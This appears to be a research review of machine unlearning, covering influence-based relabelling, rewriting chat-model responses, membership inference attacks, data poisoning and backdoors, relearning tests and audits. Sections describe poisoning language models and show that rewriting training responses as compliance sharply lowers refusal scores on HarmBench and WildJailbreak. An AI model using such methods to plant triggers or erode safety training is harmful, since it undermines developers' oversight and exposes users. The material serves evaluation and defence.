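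The experiment therefore shows that DPL does not work as an unlearning method with its default solver settings. It is weak evidence about the formula itself, because the program never computed the direction that the formula specifies. A more accurate curvature approximation might improve the results, but the method would still be limited by matching only one update.

The tests also covered only random deletion in small image classifiers. Nobody has tested DPL on forget sets that contain a whole class or a group of unusual images. Retraining without such a set changes the model much more, so DPL would have a larger effect to imitate.

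### Changing labels instead of pixels

A change to an example's label does not have to be small. Warnecke and colleagues calculate the parameter update for labels that somebody has already corrected. In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) use influence estimates to choose which labels to change. They relabel training examples that raise the loss on a small, clean validation set, instead of discarding them, and then retrain the model.

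Their argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose the model gives an example's recorded label probability $p$, so the loss is $-\log p$. With the other label, the loss would be $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is the old gradient multiplied by $-p/(1-p)$. Substituting this into the formula for edited examples gives

$$\text{shift from relabelling} = \frac{1}{1-p} \times \text{shift from deletion}.$$

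Relabelling shifts the parameters in the same direction as deletion, but twice as far when $p = 0.5$ and ten times as far when $p = 0.9$. Relabelling should therefore help more than deletion when deletion would help, but it does more harm when the influence estimate has the wrong sign. Kong and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes by constructing new label values with the same property. The proof assumes that the influence estimates are accurate and that the effects of different examples add up.

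With logistic regression, relabelling gave the lowest test loss, or tied for it, on nine of the ten datasets. On a pair of handwritten digits, the loss was 0.0245 with all the data, 0.0221 after discarding the harmful examples and 0.0207 after relabelling them. When Kong and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels, relabelling reduced the loss much more, from 1.5975 to as little as 0.0405.

The results were less consistent for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, relabelling reduced the test loss of a network with six convolutional layers from 0.7744 to 0.6052, while discarding the same kind of examples raised it slightly. In the smaller LeNet, relabelling raised the loss from 1.1641 to 1.2631. Kong and colleagues found that influence estimates in deep networks were not accurate enough to catch all the corrupted labels. They also developed a version of the method for these networks that selects examples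 by training loss instead.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to a single prediction, as its title indicates. Kong and colleagues' method aims to lower test loss rather than match the result of retraining on less data, so it is not an unlearning method.

### Rewriting responses in language models

In a chat model's training data, the response to an instruction plays the role of a label. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting influential examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their responses. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

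The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate how each training example affected the probability of an abstaining answer to 300 unanswerable questions. They ranked the examples by this estimate and took 1,600 (2.5% of the data) from each end. They expected the "helpful" examples to increase abstention and the "harmful" ones to reduce it. One helpful example was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. For each intervention, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

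Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects on abstention, sometimes opposite to what was predicted. Neither changing the weight nor using 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 produced a consistent pattern.

Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with varied statements of uncertainty.

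| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples raised abstention by 1.9 to 15.6 percentage points more than rewriting random ones. The increases were largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the scores. Replacing the responses with statements of willingness to comply reduced abstention. The models also became somewhat too cautious. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 70.7% or 67.7%, depending on which end of the ranking Luo and colleagues rewrote.

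They repeated the experiment on that model, this time with refusals of harmful requests. The next table gives safety scores on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. The unmodified model scored 84.1 out of 100.

| Change to the examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double the weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
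| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

According to the influence estimates, deleting the "helpful" examples should have made the model less safe and deleting the "harmful" ones should have made it safer, but the two deletions gave the same score. Doubling the weights gave the opposite of the predicted order.

Selecting examples by influence did not always matter for rewriting either. On another benchmark, WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples as compliance reduced the score from 79.2 to 34.6, almost as much as rewriting the "helpful" ones (33.4) and more than rewriting the "harmful" ones (47.1). Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals also halved the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

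### Selecting examples and forecasting deletion

Altering examples from either end of the ranking worked well for teaching the 7-billion-parameter model to abstain, although the influence estimates predicted opposite effects for the two ends. In the smallest model, ranking examples by the size of the score and ignoring its sign worked almost as well as using the sign. The scores evidently identified examples related to abstention, and did so better than TRAK, plain gradient comparisons or the training loss. Predicting the effect of deleting an example also requires the score to have the correct sign and an accurate size.

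The relabelling formula suggests why rewriting is much more powerful than deletion. Deleting a response that the model already fits well removes only a small gradient, while replacing it with an unlikely response adds a large one. Rewriting a response can therefore have a big effect even when deleting it has almost none.

The influence estimates may have been accurate even though deletion had weak results. Luo and colleagues computed the scores for the probability of particular abstaining answers, but measured whether the model abstained in the text it generated. The probability could have changed as predicted without changing many answers. The base models had also been pretrained, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining. Deleting a similar share of high-scoring text had a clear and specific effect in the small models that Dai and colleagues trained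 from random parameters.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies' results are compatible because they use influence estimates for very different tasks. DPL uses the estimate to decide how to change thousands of pixels so that the resulting update changes millions of parameters in the right direction. Response rewriting uses it only to rank the training examples, and takes the new responses from pools of ready-made templates. An estimate too rough to find the right direction can still be good enough to rank examples. Response rewriting also replaced whole responses, while DPL made only small changes to the images.

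The studies also used different standards. Wu and colleagues tested whether the altered data brought the model close to one retrained without the forget set, while Luo and colleagues tested whether altering the selected examples changed a behaviour more than altering random ones. Rewriting could meet the second standard but not the first, because a model trained to abstain on a question differs from one that never saw it. As it stands, rewriting would also save no computation, since every rewritten dataset required a new round of fine-tuning from the base model.

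A developer with a fixed forget set could instead use influence estimates to choose which retained examples to rewrite, then fine-tune the existing model on the rewritten versions. To find out whether this works as unlearning, researchers would have to compare the fine-tuned model with one retrained without the forget set, which neither study did.

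## Attacks and audits after unlearning

Most of the comparisons with retraining described above use averages over the whole forget set. An unlearned model can match a retrained one on average even when some deleted examples have left clear traces, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Attackers and auditors look for traces that don't show up in these averages.

### A separate test for each example

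U-LiRA is a membership inference attack for unlearned models, which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted from an earlier attack, LiRA, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Most unlearning studies had used attacks that apply one decision rule to every example, which works badly when some examples are harder than others. For instance, a model might give the correct label of an easy picture a probability of 99% without ever training on it. The correct label of a difficult picture might get 50% from models that never trained on it and 88% from models that trained on it and then unlearned it. The 88% is a strong sign of past training, but it is lower than the easy picture's 99%, so no single threshold can classify both pictures correctly.

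U-LiRA therefore uses a separate rule for each picture. The attacker trains many models on data that includes the picture, applies the unlearning method, and records the probability $p$ that each model gives the correct label. The attacker does the same with models that never trained on the picture. Each probability is converted to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 or 1, and a bell curve is fitted to each group. If the model under attack gives the converted value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the picture is

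$$\frac{N(o;\,\mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\,\mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + N(o;\,\mu_n, \sigma_n^2)},$$

where $N$ is the height of the bell curve, $u$ marks the models that unlearned the picture and $n$ marks those that never saw it. Suppose the two curves have means of 4 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 3.5 then gives an estimate of 73%. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and the estimate would always be 50%.

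Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each unlearning method, they made 40 unlearned versions of every network, deleting a different random set of 200 images from one class each time. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models to fit the bell curves and attacked the other half.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were both over 78% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The single-rule attack fell below 55% after the two most successful methods, SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning (which fine-tunes on the retain set while penalising large parameters). U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the single-rule attack was 54% accurate, U-LiRA would be 58% to 62%. The single-rule attack therefore made forgetting look more complete than it was. The two attacks ranked the unlearning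 methods in a similar order, so the simpler one may be good enough for choosing between methods.

Every method also made some of the deleted images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. One person's deletion request can expose other people's data too. After SCRUB or $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, more than half of the retained images were easier to identify as training data, and nearly 70% were after NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on retained images leads to overfitting.

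Unlearning worked less well on a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, which contained random strings, private details or wrong answers. They tried to remove each type of invented example by gradient ascent or by further training on the remaining examples. The U-LiRA attack's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher on the private details and wrong answers. On random strings, its accuracy fell after two passes of unlearning and then rose again, because the loss on the strings had risen above the level expected of a model never trained on them.

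In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning each string once its loss passed the average for models that had never trained on it. The loss on many strings kept rising anyway, because unlearning the other strings affected them too, and U-LiRA was still over 75% accurate. Oracle matching, described earlier, avoids this overshoot by correcting the output whenever it is above or below its target.

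### What U-LiRA can miss

A ruined classifier can pass U-LiRA. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a model that guesses at random treats forgotten and unseen images identically, so the attacker can't tell them apart. Hayes and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding models that failed the unlearning method's own success criteria, which for SCRUB include high accuracy on the retained images.

Another weakness of U-LiRA is that it fits bell curves to the models' outputs. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the outputs of the unlearned models form two separate clusters, but their overall mean and spread are almost the same as for models that never saw the example. U-LiRA was about 58% accurate on this case, while a version that fitted the actual shape of the distributions was nearly 80% accurate. For one real CIFAR-10 image, fitting the actual shape raised accuracy from 50.1%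 to 55.6%. Low U-LiRA accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that unlearning worked than high accuracy is that it failed.

### Poisoning as a test of unlearning

Membership attacks measure how a model responds to the deleted example itself, but a training example can also change how the model responds to other inputs. Data poisoning makes these indirect effects easy to measure. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of image classifiers and language models, then applied seven unlearning methods, supplying each with the complete list of poisoned examples. Retraining without those examples would undo the attacks completely.

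They used three attacks. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify chosen inputs, such as sentences that contain the word "Disney". An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on the whole test set. The third, Gaussian poisoning, barely affects accuracy. The attacker adds a different faint random pattern $\xi$ to each poisoned image and keeps a copy of the patterns. To test a model later, the attacker computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image, and then

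$$I = \frac{g^\top \xi}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the patterns, the values of $I$ average about zero. Training on the poisoned images raises the average. With 1,000 images, chance alone would move the average by only about 0.03, so an average of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a trace too weak to detect in any single image.

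None of the seven methods undid all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget. A method's success depended on the attack and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining, and that a method can remove an example's direct influence but leave its indirect influence.

The seven methods were gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, two forms of further training on the retain set, and two methods that change only the last layers. None uses influence functions or altered data, so the study is only indirect evidence about the two families of methods in this report. RapidUn, which uses influence-based weights, also removed poisoned triggers less completely than retraining did.

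A later benchmark, MUBox, found more mixed results, which varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with flipped labels or backdoors and again gave the unlearning methods the full list of poisoned images. On flipped labels, $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning best balanced removing the poison with keeping the model accurate. Another method, PGU, could no longer preserve test accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These results do not contradict the earlier study, which left out backdoors and mostly used small changes to correctly labelled images.

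### How quickly a model relearns

If an unlearned model picks up the deleted data much faster than a retrained model does, it has probably kept something useful from the first time. Earlier studies measured the time or number of training rounds needed to regain a given accuracy. Tran and Woo, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), use the whole learning curve instead. If $E_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $E^*$ is the lowest error that training on this set can reach, the delay is

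$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} (E_t - E^*).$$

Suppose two models both have an error 0.5 above the minimum before relearning begins, so they appear to have forgotten equally. If each step of relearning halves the first model's excess error but removes only a tenth of the second's, the first model's delay approaches 1 and the second's approaches 5.

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay before relearning as better and designed an unlearning method to increase it. The method combines training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set, and repeatedly moves all the parameters slightly towards random values. They tested it by unlearning a random 30% of Tiny ImageNet from a ResNet-50. Without gradient ascent, the method had an average gap of 2.4 percentage points from retraining, compared with 5.0 for plain fine-tuning, and the model also relearned slowly.

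A long delay can also indicate damage. SalUn had a long delay in these tests, but its accuracy on the retained images was 36 points below that of the retrained model. For convex losses, Tran and Woo prove an upper bound on the delay that depends on the starting loss and on how much the curvature of the loss varies with direction. Random noise in the parameters can increase both without removing anything specific to the forget set. As with UNSIR's relearning times, the delay should match the retrained model's rather than exceed it.

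The measure also depends on how the attacker trains. Tran and Woo added their components to two methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used the Adam training algorithm for relearning.

| Method | Share of generated images with nudity | Relearning delay |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent and noise | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530.4 |
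| SalUn with gradient ascent and noise | 0.250 | 506.5 |

The additions reduced nudity but made the model relearn faster, although they were designed to slow relearning. Tran and Woo suspect that the Adam optimizer is the cause, since their theory covers only plain gradient descent.

Relearning tests can also teach the model the forget set again. An auditor can reduce this risk by fine-tuning on some of the deleted facts and testing the model on others that cannot be inferred from them. Xu and colleagues recommend putting a reference model through the same fine-tuning. They also warn that some attacks that optimise a model's input can make it produce strings it never learned, so audits need to include such strings as a control.

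### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A language model can stop giving an answer while its internal states still contain the information. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) test for this by transplanting internal states between models. They run the original model on a question and its answer, but replace its internal state at one layer with that of another model reading the same text. The original model's remaining layers then finish the calculation. If the transplanted state still carries the fact, the original model can predict the answer.

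They first transplant states from a retrained model. Let $a_l$ be the resulting drop in the log-probability of the answer at layer $l$, which shows how much the original model knew there that the retrained one does not. They then repeat this with the unlearned model to get a drop $b_l$. Ignoring layers where $a_l$ is 0.05 or less, the Unlearning Depth Score is

$$\frac{\sum_l \min(\max(b_l, 0),\, a_l)}{\sum_l a_l}.$$

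A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means it has been removed as fully as in the retrained model. For example, if the retrained model's states cause drops of 0.5 and 1.5 at two layers, and those of the unlearned model cause drops of 0.1 and 0.3, the score is $0.4/2 = 0.2$.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on TOFU's invented authors, using a Llama model with a billion parameters. A model trained without half of the authors in the forget set scored 0.496, close to the ideal value. They also compared 30 models that had trained on the forget set with 30 that had not. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time. The threshold that best separated the groups was 0.77.

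The next table gives the scores of eight unlearning methods at their best settings. The last column combines the results of four membership attacks, and 1 means the attacks did exactly as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained model.

| Method | Depth score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 | 0.757 |
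| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 | 0.000 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO are above the line, and UNDIAL does very badly against the membership attacks, so a method can pass one kind of test and fail the other. The comparison also includes two methods that train on replacement text. AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, did well on both measures. IdkNLL, which trains it to answer "I don't know", mostly suppressed the original answer. In one IdkNLL model, the depth score was 0.624 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other facts.

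The logit lens, a simpler way to inspect internal states, feeds them directly to the model's output layer. For one fact about an author's genre, it gave an erasure score of 0.801, while transplanting gave 0.209. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the output layer could not decode it directly, but the original model's later layers could still use it.

The depth score cannot detect when unlearning has changed a model more than retraining would have, because the formula caps each layer's contribution. It also requires a retrained model, although leaving that model out hardly changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models. The tests covered only short facts added by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

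### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced a model's parameters, because training with or without a given example can produce the same parameters. For example, if a model fits the mean of 1, 2, 2 and 3, its parameter is 2. Deleting one of the 2s leaves the mean unchanged, so an auditor cannot tell from the parameter whether the deletion took place.

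A saved record of training may not show whether a model was trained on a particular example either. Each update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and a different batch without the example could have the same average. An exact match may be hard to find for a large network, but a close one is enough if the auditor allows for rounding errors.

The argument rules out proof from parameters alone, but a single model can still provide strong evidence that data remains. If a model completes a random 20-character string that an auditor planted in the forget set, it almost certainly trained on the string. Gaussian poisoning relies on the same idea. Failure to produce the string is much weaker evidence that the data is gone, because the model may still contain it.

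Chance also affects tests of single models. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of their training batches. On average, U-LiRA estimated a probability of over 90% that the image had been in the training data, but it gave the wrong answer for ten of the models. U-LiRA and KLoM run the unlearning procedure many times instead of relying on one model, so in that sense they already audit procedures.

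Checking that a developer followed a procedure is useful only if the procedure works. For full retraining, the auditor only needs to confirm that the forget set was absent from the training data and that the developer released the resulting model. For certified removal, the auditor must also check that the proof's assumptions hold. An influence update to a deep network has no such proof, so confirming that the developer computed it correctly does not show that the data's effect is gone. The errors in the Deep Perturbation Learning experiments show that the auditor would need to inspect the code as well as the description.

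### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a developer using influence functions or altered training data to answer deletion requests in a deployed product. Companies may do so without publishing it, so how widely they use these methods is unknown. Xu and colleagues, who surveyed research up to August 2026, conclude that testing a model is not enough to establish that data has been removed from a whole system.

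Products also store information outside the model. A person's old address may pass from a database record into a profile summary and then into a saved response. Xu and colleagues describe an audit that planted made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories for chat assistants. After the auditors deleted the original messages, the assistants could still reveal some of the secrets from summaries, with a worst leakage score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and deleting everything derived from the messages reduced it to zero.

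Releasing an unlearned model can also create a new leak, because anyone who has the versions from before and after the update can compare them. Xu and colleagues cite work in which this comparison exposed what the developer had removed.
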